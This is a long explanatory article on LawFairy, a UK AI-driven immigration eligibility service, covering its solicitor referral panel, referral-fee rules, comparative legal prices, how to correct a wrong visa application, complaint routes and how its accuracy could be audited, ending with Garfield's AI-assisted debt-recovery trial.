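Family cases often rely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private and family life. A government can interfere with that right only if the interference is proportionate, so someone must weigh the harm to the family against the public interest in controlling immigration, and there is no formula for doing that.

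Jenks was describing whole cases, but many cases contain both kinds of question. Suppose Leila wants to join her husband in the UK on a visa route with a minimum income requirement, and he earns £600 a year too little. A rules engine can determine that she fails this requirement. But the couple's daughter, who lives with him, is halfway through hospital treatment and cannot safely travel. A lawyer might argue that refusing Leila would disproportionately interfere with their family life.

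The software should report that Leila fails the income condition, flag a possible Article 8 argument and refer her to a lawyer. If it stopped at the income test, she might give up, and any score it gave the family's hardship would be a guess. It can flag the Article 8 argument only if it asks about the daughter's health. Before referring her, it should look for simpler solutions. If the husband's pay will rise by £1,000 in February, Leila may only need to wait.

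LawFairy's authorisation announcement promised that law firms would receive completed eligibility assessments, the relevant facts arranged as legal analysis, and an audit trail (LawFairy calls the package a "fully assembled case file"). In Leila's case, a useful file would contain:

- the question for the solicitor, which is whether refusal would be disproportionate
- the husband's income, his payslips, and the date of the income rule that the engine applied
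- the other routes it tested and why each one failed
- the daughter's age, nationality and medical letters, with a note of any facts that nobody has documented
- earlier refusals, approaching deadlines and any conditions the engine did not assess
- Leila's account in her own words

The announcement contrasts LawFairy's files with the "unstructured narratives" that law firms usually receive. A structured file is better for a salary test, but in an Article 8 case the narrative is part of the evidence, and a solicitor may notice something in it that LawFairy's questions did not cover. Because of its duty of confidentiality, LawFairy would normally need Leila's consent before sending the file.

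### Who is on the panel

In November 2026 LawFairy's referral panel had 12 law firms and a handful of consultant solicitors. According to Rose, clients choose whether and when to involve a lawyer. The article does not state whether they also choose which lawyer, or how LawFairy selects panel members. It names only one member, Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, who took on Tony's case.

A consultant solicitor is self-employed but practises through a regulated law firm and usually shares fees with it. *What is a consultant solicitor*, a guide from Nexa Law, which uses this model, explains that the host firm provides insurance, compliance and administration. Setfords, where Ashley-Tagoe is a consultant, calls itself the largest "platform firm" in the UK, and its *Join us* page advertises more than 180 support staff.

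The SRA uses the term "freelance solicitors" for solicitors who practise alone, in their own names, without having their practice authorised. Immigration practices must have authorisation unless another suitable regulator covers them, so an ordinary freelancer could not take LawFairy's referrals.

Some clients may qualify for legal aid, which pays for a lawyer out of public funds, but Setfords cannot offer it. *Immigration and Asylum Fees*, the price list of another law firm, Leigh Day, says the firm's immigration team has a legal aid contract and that eligibility depends on the type of case, its merits and the client's finances. LawFairy has not announced whether anyone on its panel does legal aid work. If nobody does, it should tell clients who might be eligible to look elsewhere before they agree to a private fee.

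### Paying for introductions

Law firms in England can generally pay each other for introducing clients. Birmingham Law Society's *Referral fees and fee sharing* gives two exceptions, for clients facing criminal proceedings and for cases under a statutory ban, which covers personal injury. A solicitor could therefore lawfully pay LawFairy for introducing an ordinary visa client.

However, the SRA's code for solicitors requires them to tell clients about any financial or other interest in a referral. The same rule applies to firms. LawFairy must disclose its own interest, and the solicitor who receives the client must also disclose LawFairy's interest. Any agreement to share fees must be in writing. If a payment looks like a referral fee, the SRA will treat it as one unless the solicitor can show otherwise, so calling it a marketing charge would not help.

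Under the SRA's code for firms, LawFairy must also account to clients for any financial benefit, such as a commission, that it receives as a result of their instructions, unless they have agreed otherwise.

Disclosure does not make a bad referral acceptable. The SRA says in a warning notice about referral fees that a referral must be in the client's best interests and must not compromise the solicitor's independence. Solicitors must be able to produce evidence that an arrangement with an introducer does not affect their advice. The notice is for personal injury firms, but every solicitor has a duty to act independently and in each client's best interests.

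LawFairy's authorisation and launch announcements do not mention a referral fee, and neither does Rose's report. LawFairy could still be charging one and complying with the rules, which require it to tell the clients concerned but not the public.

The size of any referral fee would matter because LawFairy's designers decide which answers trigger a referral. If a solicitor charged £2,500 and paid LawFairy 10%, LawFairy would receive £250, more than it charges for the report, and would have a reason to refer more of the doubtful cases. A flat fee for joining the panel would weaken that incentive, since LawFairy would earn nothing extra from each referral.

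Subscriptions could have a similar effect. If panel members also subscribe to LawFairy's software, LawFairy has a commercial reason to keep them happy even if they don't pay it for individual clients. The SRA's wording, "financial or other interest", is broad enough that LawFairy should probably disclose these subscriptions too.

### What £149 buys from a solicitor

Kingsley Napley, a law firm with a large private immigration practice, charges £750 an hour for a partner and £260 for a paralegal. Before VAT, £149 would buy about 12 minutes of the partner's time or 34 minutes of the paralegal's. Leigh Day charges £450 an hour for its most experienced lawyers and £145 for trainees and paralegals, so £149 would buy about 20 minutes with one of those lawyers or just over an hour with a trainee or paralegal.

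A consultation for initial advice at Leigh Day usually takes two to four hours, which costs £500 to £1,000 with a recently qualified lawyer at £250 an hour. There are cheaper options. Immigration and Visa Solicitors' *Legal case assessment* offers a first meeting with a solicitor or barrister for £250, including second opinions on applications that have already started. Scomo's price list, *Immigration pricing transparency*, includes an application-checking service for £350.

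The £250 meeting is the fairest comparison with LawFairy's report. The meeting costs £101 more, but the lawyer can ask follow-up questions and give a view on matters that need judgement. It might have suited Tony, who already knew that something was wrong with his application.

Having a solicitor prepare the whole application costs much more. The SRA's *Transparency Rules* require firms that advertise this work to publish their prices, except for asylum applications. The table includes two more price lists, Stephenson Harwood's *Immigration Pricing* and Howes Percival's *Immigration Applications*. All the figures exclude VAT and Home Office charges. Scomo's and Howes Percival's prices date from spring 2025 and may have risen since.

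| Firm | Type of application | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Scomo | Citizenship | £950–£1,500 |
| Scomo | Settlement | £1,000–£2,500 |
| Leigh Day | Citizenship | £1,000–£3,500 |
| Leigh Day | Family life | £1,500–£3,500 |
| Leigh Day | Complex human rights case outside the rules | £2,500–£5,000 |
| Howes Percival | Settlement for a Skilled Worker | £2,000–£3,500 |
| Kingsley Napley | Citizenship | £3,950–£5,000 |
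| Kingsley Napley | Family route | £6,000–£7,500 |
| Stephenson Harwood | Simple case on any of its listed routes | £3,000–£7,999 |
| Stephenson Harwood | Highly complex case | £25,000–£60,000 |

Many of the lower prices are for the kind of case LawFairy's software can handle alone. Howes Percival's price range is for applications with no discretionary elements. Kingsley Napley likewise assumes that the client meets the rules without needing discretion and has no criminal record or history of breaking immigration rules. A client whom LawFairy refers because part of the case needs judgement may not fit those assumptions, and should expect to pay more than the advertised price.

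VAT adds 20% for most clients who live in the UK, which would turn a £2,000 fee into £2,400. According to Leigh Day's price list, clients abroad usually do not pay it. The published reports of LawFairy's £149 price do not specify whether it includes VAT.

Home Office charges are separate. Stephenson Harwood warns that they can reach £10,000 for one application, and many applicants also pay the Immigration Health Surcharge, a contribution towards the cost of the health service. Applicants pay the same charges whether they use LawFairy, a solicitor or neither, so the charges affect the comparison only if good advice stops someone from paying for an application that was bound to fail.

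### Saving money or paying twice

The report saves the most money for people who can manage without a solicitor. A Skilled Worker with five years of continuous residence, few absences and a clean record could buy the report, gather the documents on the checklist and apply for settlement alone. At Howes Percival's prices, that would save at least £1,851. However, the applicant would have no solicitor to review the documents, write a covering letter or deal with questions from the Home Office.

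It can also save money for someone who does not qualify under any route. If the report is right, £149 is a low price for finding that out before paying a solicitor or the Home Office.

The comparison with a £250 meeting is closer. If 100 people went straight to the meeting, they would spend £25,000 in total. If they all bought LawFairy's report first, the reports would cost £14,900, leaving £10,100, enough for 40 meetings. Buying the report first would therefore be cheaper for the group if no more than 40 of them still needed the meeting. LawFairy has not published what proportion of its clients go on to see a lawyer.

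People who already intend to hire a solicitor for the whole application are likely to pay twice. Kingsley Napley and Leigh Day include an initial assessment in their fees, and Stephenson Harwood's service includes advice on the appropriate route. Someone who takes a LawFairy report to one of these firms has already paid £149 for part of that work and gets the money back only if the solicitor reduces the fee.

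A discount is possible because a well-organised file saves the solicitor time. For a lawyer who charges £250 an hour, £149 covers about 36 minutes, and a good file could easily save that much on a complicated travel history. But the solicitor must still check the facts before relying on them, which takes some of that time. With a fixed fee, the firm can also keep the remaining saving instead of passing it on to the client. Panasar told Legal Futures that he expected the "margin improvement for law firms" to be "very significant". Margins improve when costs fall by more than prices do, so he evidently expects firms to keep much of the benefit.

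Clients can find out whether the report lowers the solicitor's fee by asking for two quotes, one with the report and one without. If the quotes are the same, the report has not saved them money on the solicitor, though it may still have helped them decide whether to hire one.

Someone like Leila would ideally learn that she needs a lawyer before she pays for the report. A few free questions about family circumstances, fear of returning home and past refusals could identify many such cases. LawFairy's launch announcements do not mention a free check like this.

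### A layer between the public and the profession

Panasar says LawFairy's "new layer" will bring people to lawyers "better informed, clearer about the work they need and ready to instruct". This benefits clients, because someone who knows that the only doubtful point in their visa application is a seven-month absence can ask for advice on that absence and compare quotes, without first paying a lawyer to identify the problem.

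Solicitors benefit from clients who have already organised their facts and probably have a case worth pursuing, but they may also lose work. Pranav Srivastava, the New Delhi lawyer, told Thomas that routine work is a key source of steady billable hours and that technology will reduce it. Daniel Lundqvist of the International Bar Association expects the market to split, with AI providers handling routine work in large volumes and traditional firms taking the cases that need judgement. LawFairy and its panel already divide the work roughly this way.

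Legal Futures' *Immigration platform “to help law firms attract clients”* describes an earlier intermediary, Immpact, a platform from 2024 that aimed to supply law firms with "very strong leads" for a monthly subscription. LawFairy adds a legal assessment that the client pays for and can use without hiring a lawyer.

The greatest financial risk for clients is being sent to an expensive solicitor when a cheaper one would do. In the table, fees for a citizenship application range from £950 to £5,000. That difference of £4,050 is 27 times the £149 price of LawFairy's report, so the choice of solicitor affects the total far more than the report does. Some expensive firms will be worth the money in a difficult case, but a client with a simple case has little reason to pay for them. Since the SRA already requires law firms to publish their immigration prices, LawFairy could show clients the panel's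 fees side by side, along with any payment it receives from each member. Clients could also take their reports to a solicitor outside the panel.

Steering can also affect the quality of advice. A panel solicitor is often the first lawyer to read a LawFairy report closely, and so the most likely to notice a mistake in it. A solicitor who depends on LawFairy for new clients might find it awkward to tell one of them that the report was wrong. Ashley-Tagoe did find further problems in Tony's case, and there is no sign that she held anything back. But the pressure would grow if a few solicitors got most of their work from the panel. A client with serious doubts about a report would do better to take it to a lawyer with no connection to LawFairy.

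## Correcting a wrong application and complaining about bad advice

A client who learns that an adviser chose the wrong visa route has to correct the application and may also want their money back. Correcting the application is more urgent, because some immigration deadlines are only 14 days and a person who misses one can lose the right to work or stay. The rules below applied to most visa routes in early December 2026. The EU Settlement Scheme, for EU and Swiss citizens who lived in the UK before 2021 and their families, has its own rules.

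### Before the application goes in

The client's options depend on when their current permission to stay expires. If they apply to extend or change it before that date, section 3C of the Immigration Act 1971 automatically extends it, usually on the same conditions, until the Home Office decides. In an example from the charity Right to Remain, Marek's visa expires on 10 March, so he is protected if he applies on 1 March but not if he applies on 15 March.

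Suppose Nadia's student permission expires on 20 October 2026, and on 9 October she finds that her adviser has drafted an application for the wrong work route. She can abandon the draft and has 11 days to submit the right one.

If Nadia misses the 20 October deadline, she becomes an overstayer. The Home Office can disregard up to 14 days of overstaying, but its *Applications from overstayers* (2026) requires a good reason "beyond the control of the applicant or their representative", such as emergency hospital treatment or a close family bereavement. An adviser's mistake probably wouldn't count, because the adviser is the representative and could have avoided it. Even if the Home Office accepts her reason, she can't work while she waits for a decision.

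### After submission

Suppose the adviser submitted the wrong application on 15 October and Nadia finds out on 10 November, while the Home Office is still considering it. Her student permission has expired, so she is in the UK lawfully only because of section 3C.

She should not start by withdrawing her application. The government page *Cancel your visa, immigration or citizenship application* says that people who applied from inside the UK may not need to cancel if they want a different visa. They can submit the right application before the Home Office decides the first one, and the new application replaces the old. The Home Office calls this varying an application. The table compares Nadia's two choices, using the Home Office's *Validation, variation, voiding and withdrawal of applications* (2026) and the government's refund rules. It assumes that her first application was valid, that she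 made both applications online and that she has already given her fingerprints and photograph.

| | Vary the application | Withdraw it and apply again |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to stay | Continues under section 3C | Ends on the day she withdraws |
| First application fee | Home Office refunds it | Usually lost |
| Date that counts for section 3C | 15 October | None, because the new application is late |
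| Rules the Home Office applies | Those in force when she varies | Those in force when she reapplies |

Withdrawing an application does less harm to someone whose current permission still has months to run, because that permission continues. According to the government's refund page, anyone who cancels before giving fingerprints and a photograph at an appointment gets the application fee back, normally within four weeks. Applicants who cancel at any time before the decision get the health surcharge back in full.

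An applicant who varies an application must still provide fingerprints and a photograph by the deadline for the first application, under Home Office changes made in September and in force since 8 October 2026. If Nadia had not yet done so and her deadline was 13 November, switching on 10 November would leave her three days. The new route must also be open to people with her kind of permission. A visitor, for example, normally can't switch to the Skilled Worker route from inside the UK. If Nadia goes to Paris for a weekend before the decision, the Home Office will treat her application as withdrawn.

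Sometimes a caseworker spots the mistake first. If the applicant used the right form but seems to have ticked the wrong category, the Home Office tells caseworkers to write and offer to amend it. If the form looks wrong, the caseworker writes to suggest independent advice and invite a new application. Either way, the applicant has 14 days, and then the caseworker considers the original application as it stands. An applicant whose adviser receives these letters should ask to see them, because the adviser who made the mistake may be slow to mention it.

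People applying from abroad have no UK permission to protect. The Home Office does not yet apply its variation procedure to them in practice, so it is usually simplest to cancel the application before the fingerprint appointment and submit a new one.

### After a refusal

Applicants refused on most work and study routes can ask for an administrative review, in which a different Home Office official checks the decision for mistakes. This is nearly useless to someone who applied under the wrong route. Under the *Immigration Rules Appendix Administrative Review*, the reviewer considers only the original application and checks whether the caseworker applied the rules and guidance correctly. If Nadia did not qualify for the route on her form, the refusal was right, and the reviewer can't grant her a different visa.

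An administrative review costs £80, and applicants have 14 days to ask for one if they are in the UK or 28 days if they are abroad. The government's *Ask for a visa administrative review* says the result can take 12 months or more. The *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* gives an average of 362 days in 2024, against an original target of 28. Appeals to a tribunal are mainly for people whose human rights or protection claims the Home Office has refused. Someone in the UK generally has 14 days to appeal.

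For Nadia, a new application is the better remedy. If the Home Office refuses her on 1 December and she applies under the right route by 15 December, it will disregard her overstaying. The rules also allow her to apply within 14 days of the end of the period for requesting a review, but she has little reason to wait that long. The new application ends any review and, with it, her section 3C permission, so she must stop working until she gets a decision. An employer who knowingly kept her on would commit a criminal offence.

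Her section 3C permission would continue while a review was pending, so she could keep working. That makes even a hopeless review tempting, but an adviser should not suggest one just to gain time. The First-tier Tribunal set out in *Kesejini* that the Immigration Services Commissioner must ensure, as far as practicable, that advisers do not abuse immigration procedures or advise anyone else to.

If the refusal had come on 18 October, Nadia would have had two days to submit the right application before her student permission expired, and section 3C would have protected her while she waited. An early refusal can do less harm than a late one, provided the client hears about it immediately.

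### Complaining about the adviser

The client should complain first to the firm that gave the advice, and ask for a copy of the file at the same time, because the next lawyer will need it. A useful complaint identifies the route the adviser chose, the condition the client could not meet and the amount paid. An eligibility report like LawFairy's could help by showing which condition the client did not meet, but it would be weaker evidence of what the client had told the adviser months earlier.

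If a solicitors' firm does not resolve the complaint, the client can go to the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about poor service from regulated lawyers in England and Wales. One of its published cases resembles Tony's. A man it calls Mr R paid a firm to apply for a work visa, and the Home Office refused the application because he was not eligible for that type of visa. He asked the firm for a full refund, arguing that its work had been worthless to him, but the firm did not reply.

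The Ombudsman's investigator found that Mr R had been ineligible, so the application could not have succeeded. Once the investigator pointed this out, the firm agreed to refund him in full. It also had to pay a £400 case fee because its service was poor and it had handled the complaint unreasonably. The Ombudsman noted that the firm could have settled the matter much sooner by replying earlier.

Mr R had a refusal letter as evidence. Someone who catches the error while the application is still a draft has lost less, but may find it harder to argue that all the work was worthless, because passport copies and bank statements can often be reused in the new application. A partial refund might be fair in that case. The case study mentions no compensation for Home Office fees or lost time. A client with large losses of this kind may need to sue for negligence.

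Complaints about registered advisers who are not lawyers go to the Immigration Advice Authority. In *Kesejini*, two people complained about an adviser who had taken their money for an innovator visa and never submitted the application. The Commissioner told him to repay about £100,000 within 10 working days, recommended a written apology and cancelled his registration. The complaints dated from early 2022, but the tribunal did not rule on his appeal until March 2025, so clients who need their money for a new application may not get it back in time.

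Neither scheme is designed for people who paid someone with no registration at all. They can report the offence to the Authority and try to recover their money in court.

### How the regulator polices advisers

Getting a refund is separate from getting an adviser struck off, as a tribunal ruling from September 2026 shows. *Immigration firm wins appeal against licence removal* (Rose, 2026) reports on YV Enterprise, a Liverpool firm where six people handled more than 900 cases. Two asylum clients had complained, and the firm had charged £2,600 although its published scale was £960 each. The Commissioner cancelled the firm's authorisation in November 2025, but the firm won its appeal.

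The tribunal agreed that the firm had kept poor records, failed to explain its fees properly and taken too long to transfer the clients' file. But it rejected the more serious allegations that the firm had fabricated documents, told clients to hide its involvement from the Home Office and deliberately misled the regulator. The remaining faults did not make the firm unfit to give advice, and the tribunal thought monitoring and better systems could correct them. It added that cancellation would have been disproportionate.

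In these appeals the tribunal decides for itself whether the adviser is fit and competent at the date of the hearing, not whether the client should get a refund. An adviser who once chose the wrong route could therefore owe a client money and still deserve to stay on the register, particularly after fixing whatever caused the mistake. The Commissioner sometimes loses. In March 2026 the tribunal also allowed an appeal by another firm, Migrate Group, and sent the case back.

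Records were central to both *Kesejini* and the YV ruling. Kesejini could not produce any notes made at the time of his conversations with clients, and the tribunal was reluctant to accept his recollections without documents. A rules engine that logs every answer and step would avoid that failing.

### When the software gets it wrong

LawFairy is an SRA-authorised firm, so a client unhappy with its report would complain to LawFairy and then to the Legal Ombudsman, as with any other law firm. This is more complicated when a solicitor has relied on the report.

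Omar, an invented client, has a job offer at £15 an hour for 60 hours a week. These figures come from the Home Office's example of its rule that only pay for the first 48 hours a week counts. Suppose LawFairy's engine left out this cap, though there is no evidence that the real engine does. It would recommend the Skilled Worker route, even though Omar's countable pay is too low. He would have qualified as the partner of his British wife. Omar takes the report to a solicitor on the panel, who charges £2,000 and submits the Skilled Worker application without checking the calculation. The Home Office refuses it.

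The audit trail would show that Omar entered 60 hours and £15, and that the engine compared his full pay with the threshold without applying the cap. That is strong evidence that the mistake was LawFairy's and not his. If he had typed 48 hours by mistake, the trail would show that, and the dispute would be about whether the question was clear. To settle it, LawFairy would need to have kept the exact wording he saw. The trail would not prove what Omar told the solicitor, or whether the solicitor read past the first page.

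LawFairy owed Omar a competent assessment and would remain accountable for the error even though a separate company owns the engine. The solicitor also owed him competent advice, and relying on the software is a poor defence for missing a standard salary rule when the hours were in the file. The solicitor's responsibility could be different if Omar had hired them only to upload his documents and they had made that limit clear in writing. Without such a limit, both firms would probably be at fault.

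If LawFairy and the solicitor's firm are both liable for the same loss, English law generally lets Omar recover all of it from either one, and the firms then settle between themselves how much each should pay. LawFairy's insurer would handle a claim over the report, and the solicitor's firm's insurer would handle a claim over the application. LawFairy might argue that any competent solicitor would have caught the error, while the solicitor might argue that the report caused it. LawFairy could also try to recover money from the software company, depending on the terms of its licence, which are unpublished.

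Omar should complain to each firm separately, and could take both complaints to the Legal Ombudsman. Full refunds would give him £149 from LawFairy and £2,000 from the solicitor. If he lost the job, his losses could be far greater, so the insurance matters more to him than LawFairy's small fee. In the meantime he still has to apply as a partner, and if he is in the UK, his 14 days have already started.

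Sönke Lund told Thomas he was concerned about whether existing complaints systems are ready for disputes in which "no individual lawyer exercised judgement". But Omar does not need to find a lawyer who made a bad judgement, because the SRA's rules make the firm accountable for its service. Any solicitor who takes the case on also has separate duties.

That reply is convincing for an error like the missing cap, because an ombudsman can compare the report with the rule and see that the advice was wrong, much as in Mr R's case. Lund's doubt is stronger when the engine misses an unusual exception that its designers never considered. An ombudsman can ask what a reasonable human adviser would have noticed in the client's story, but for software would look at why the designers left the exception out, how they tested the questions and whether the report warned of its limits. Few clients would know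 to ask for this evidence, so the Ombudsman's investigators would have to request it.

A complaint also deals with only one client, and Omar would not be the only one affected. The SRA's code for firms requires a firm to be open with clients when something goes wrong and to put matters right if possible. After Omar's complaint, LawFairy should therefore warn the other clients whose results were wrong, some of whom might still have time to change their applications.

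## Judging how well the service works

A complaint reveals one wrong report, usually after it has done harm. Finding out how often LawFairy's reports are right also requires counting the correct ones. The firm has so far announced one consumer result, Tony's.

### Four kinds of success

Tony's case could count as a success if the assessment was legally correct, if he understood it, if the Home Office granted the visa, or if he did better than he would have done elsewhere. Any of these can be true without the others.

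A correct assessment does not guarantee a student visa. Vanguard's *Nigerians rank third in UK student visa interview refusals [see list]* (2026) reports that officials found the applicant not credible in 9,043 of 11,415 interviews between May and October 2026. Many of these students could not explain why they had chosen their university or course. Some refusals reportedly mentioned that the student did not know how many trees were on the campus. A caseworker could refuse such a student even if a rules engine had correctly found that they had a university place and enough money. Oliver Rae, a senior Home Office official, conceded that "we don't always get the decisions right". Caseworkers can presumably also err in the applicant's favour, so a grant does not prove that the assessment was correct.

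| Kind of success | How to check it | Evidence from Tony's case |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment was legally correct | An independent specialist compares the facts with the rules | Indirect: a solicitor took the corrected application forward and the Home Office approved it |
| The client understood it | The client explains the result and what would change it | Tony says he understood |
| The Home Office granted the visa | Read the decision | Yes, after a solicitor's work |
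| The client did better than with the alternatives | Compare similar clients who used other services | Better than with his first adviser, otherwise unknown |

The visa grant is the case's strongest evidence that the service works, but LawFairy shares the credit with Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, who found further problems after the software had run.

Tony said he understood the reasoning, which is direct evidence that he did, but people often think they understand something when they don't. A better check would be to change one of his facts and ask him whether he would still qualify. He also had a solicitor from the same day, who may have explained some of the reasoning to him.

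Almost anything would have been better than continuing under the wrong visa category. It is harder to show that the service did better than a first meeting with a solicitor, because a competent solicitor would probably have noticed the wrong category too.

### How much one success proves

Suppose LawFairy's service is either very good, with 95% of cases ending well, or mediocre, with 70%. One success is about 1.36 times (0.95 ÷ 0.70) as likely if the service is very good. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that it is very good at about 58%. If the next nine randomly chosen cases also succeeded, the ten successes together would be about 21 times as likely from a very good service as from a mediocre one, which would be fairly strong evidence.

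Even 1.36 is too high, because LawFairy chose which case to publicise. Suppose five consumers' cases had finished and the firm would have announced any success among them. The mediocre service would have a success to announce 99.8% of the time, and a service that succeeded only 30% of the time would have one 83% of the time. The announcement would then barely distinguish a good service from a bad one. Rose calls Tony's case the "first successful completion", which doesn't rule out an earlier failure, though there is no evidence of one.

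The solicitor's involvement further weakens the evidence about the software. For example, one engine might name the right route 95% of the time and another 70%. If a solicitor corrects nine out of ten wrong routes, and every application on the right route succeeds while all others fail, the approval rates would be 99.5% and 97%. An approval would be only 1.03 times as likely with the better engine, because the solicitor would have corrected most of the other engine's mistakes.

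A run of correct cases is much more informative, provided someone outside the firm picks the cases at random and checks them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* such cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with *n* correct cases, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 cases, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

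| Cases checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Showing that the error rate is below roughly 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. One such case is almost no evidence of a low error rate, and Tony's can't be counted as error-free because nobody independent has checked the assessment.

### Most applications succeed anyway

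The Home Office approves most applications on most visa routes, so a single approval is weak evidence that the service works well. The Home Office's *Why do people come to the UK?* (2026) reports that refusals made up 15% of decisions on Skilled Worker and Health and Care Worker visas in the year to June 2026, up from 7% in 2023.

Other common applications are approved even more often. Singh (2026), in *UK study visa refusals hit 11-year high, Indian student grants fall 29%*, cites an outside analysis of Home Office data that found a 6.4% refusal rate for study visas in the year to September 2026. Over the same period, the Home Office approved 265,000 citizenship applications and rejected 13,298, an approval rate of about 95%, according to Fakti.bg's *Record* (2026). The law firm Reiss Edwards puts the approval rate for Skilled Worker extensions inside the UK at around 98% in 2025. Asylum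 is the exception, with a grant rate of 38% in the year to June 2026 (EIN, 2026), but LawFairy sends protection claims, among other cases, to a human.

A visa service that added nothing could therefore still see about 85% to 98% of its clients approved. Tony's chances are harder to estimate because his route is unpublished and the averages come from people who mostly had reason to think they qualified for the route they chose. He was about to apply, or had applied, under the wrong route, so switching probably made a large difference for him. The averages are more relevant to LawFairy's ordinary customers, many of whom would have chosen the right route without help.

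Approval rates also leave out people who don't apply. Suppose 1,000 people buy a report, of whom 800 qualify for a visa and 200 do not. The engine wrongly rejects 80 of the 800 and wrongly clears 10 of the 200. If everyone follows the report and the Home Office decides every case correctly, 730 people apply and 720 succeed. LawFairy could truthfully advertise an approval rate of nearly 99%, although it had given 90 people the wrong answer, including one in ten of those who qualified.

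### The thousands of tests

LawFairy's best evidence of accuracy is the thousands of tests that Panasar described to Legal Futures in February 2026. The strength of that evidence depends on what the tests involved.

It is unclear who decided the correct answers. Panasar told Artificial Lawyer that lawyers had "validated" the encoded rules. They might have worked out the answers to test cases themselves, without seeing the engine's, or they might have read the engine's answers and found nothing wrong, which is a much easier test to pass. If Panasar set the correct answers himself, matching them would be weaker evidence of accuracy, because he also designed the rules.

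The difficulty of the cases matters as much as their number. An engine could pass 1,000 tests on salaries far above the threshold and fail the first one that involved an unusual absence from the UK. Since a deterministic engine always gives the same result for the same facts, running one case 50 times provides no more evidence of accuracy than running it once. Developers often rerun a fixed set of tests after each change to a program. This is good practice, but it means that a total of 3,000 tests could come from only 100 different cases, each run 30 times.

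It is also unclear how thoroughly the tests covered each route. If "thousands" means 2,000 different cases, spread evenly over the 55 routes LawFairy covered when it opened in April, each route had about 36. Even if LawFairy got all 36 right and they were typical of real clients' cases, the error rate on that route could still be as high as 8%. LawFairy has since added about 15 routes, which the tests Panasar described in February may not have covered.

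The firm could answer most of these doubts without revealing its code by publishing a few hundred test cases with their expected answers, the lawyers' reasons and the engine's first-attempt results. Digital Government Hub has a useful precedent in four US experiments on using language models with the rules for food assistance and public health insurance. The researchers published their scoring criteria and other materials, so outsiders can see what counted as a correct answer.

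### A fair audit

Invented test cases can show that the engine handles the situations its testers thought of, but measuring how well it serves real clients requires auditing real reports. Someone outside LawFairy should do this, perhaps a university or the firm's insurer.

LawFairy would give the auditor a list of every consumer assessment from a fixed period, such as six months, including those for clients who asked for a refund or never came back. The auditor would choose cases at random. With the clients' consent, two immigration solicitors who take no referrals from LawFairy would assess each case independently. They would see the client's answers and the date of the assessment but not the software's conclusion, because it is easy to find reasons for an answer you have already seen. A third specialist would settle any disagreement. If the three concluded that a case had no definite answer,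 the correct result would be a referral to a lawyer.

The solicitors should assess each case twice. The first assessment, based only on what the client typed, tests the rules engine. The second, made after interviewing the client and reading the documents, tests the whole service, including the questionnaire. LawFairy would need to know whether errors came mainly from the encoded rules or from clients' answers, because better encoding would not fix a badly worded question.

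The auditor should count false "eligible" and false "not eligible" results separately because they cause different harms. A client wrongly told that they qualify may lose the application fee and have a refusal on their record, while one wrongly told that they don't may give up a job or leave the country. A false "eligible" would be any recommended route that was closed to the client, and a false "not eligible" would be any open route that the report ruled out. Because each report covers many routes, it could contain both errors.

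If four out of five reports find a suitable route, a random sample of 300 would include only about 60 that do not. Even if all 60 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for such reports would be about 5%. To lower the bound to 1% for both kinds of report, the auditor would need about 300 of each, all correct.

Demanding a perfect score would be unfair, because a service with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is probably excellent, would handle 300 cases without a mistake only about 22% of the time. The auditor should publish the number of errors and the range of error rates consistent with it. One error in 300, for example, gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the error rate.

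The two solicitors' separate answers would also provide a human benchmark at no extra cost. If they disagreed in 6% of the cases that turned out to have a definite answer, at least one of them would have been wrong each time, and a 3% error rate for the software would look good by comparison.

Some clients will take the report and apply alone. They matter most to the audit because no solicitor has corrected the software's mistakes. The auditor should contact them about a year later to ask whether they applied, under which route and with what result. Many will not reply. Suppose the auditor writes to 300 clients, 180 reply, and nine of those were refused. The refusal rate is 5% among those who replied, but across all 300 it could be from 3% to 43%, depending on what happened to the other 120. Asking clients, when they buy the report, for permission to contact them later would help narrow that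 range.

None of this would show whether clients did better with LawFairy than they would have with the alternatives. To test that, a researcher could randomly assign volunteers to be offered either LawFairy's report or a first meeting with a solicitor, then compare their results and total costs. If 85% of one group and 95% of the other eventually got visas, the study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

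Such work is expensive for a small firm. If two solicitors each spent half an hour on each of 600 files at £250 an hour, the basic review would cost £150,000, about what LawFairy earns from 1,000 reports. A first audit of 100 files would cost £25,000 and, if it found no errors, would put the error rate below about 3%. That would be far better evidence than anything the firm has published so far.

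### Garfield's trial and its 600 claims

Garfield, the debt-recovery firm, has published more about its results. Its first trial win was for Tamires Camal Taquidir, an HR consultant whom a hospitality business had not paid. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that she won £7,000 after a three-hour trial at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026, and that she had paid Garfield about £400. The court also dismissed the business's counterclaim.

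Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* lists what Taquidir produced with the software, including the particulars of claim (the formal statement of her case), a response to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for trial. She then decided not to represent herself. Garfield's Philip Young got the names of some junior barristers, and she chose Dominic Li.

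This is better evidence than Tony's approval in one respect. The business had a solicitor and a barrister with good reason to attack weak documents, and a contested claim is much less likely to succeed by default than a visa application. But Li said the case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. In such disputes, witnesses and cross-examination can matter more than documents.

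According to Legal Cheek's *Robot triumphs at Wandsworth CC*, Li thought the documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial", though Garfield had instructed him. The judge's opinion of them is unknown. Young says the judge must have realised that Garfield was involved and takes her silence as a compliment, but judges rarely comment on who drafted a document. The Law Gazette notes that the judgment has not been published, so outsiders can't check how much the documents contributed.

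The £400 covers Garfield's fees. The accounts of the trial do not give Li's fee or the court fees. The court ordered the business to pay £7,000, but the accounts do not show whether it has. Young told Legal Futures that Taquidir could not afford lawyers and that the case would not have existed without Garfield. If so, she would otherwise have had to write off the debt, and she did much better with the software. She could also have brought the claim herself, as small claimants often do, but nobody knows how that would have gone.

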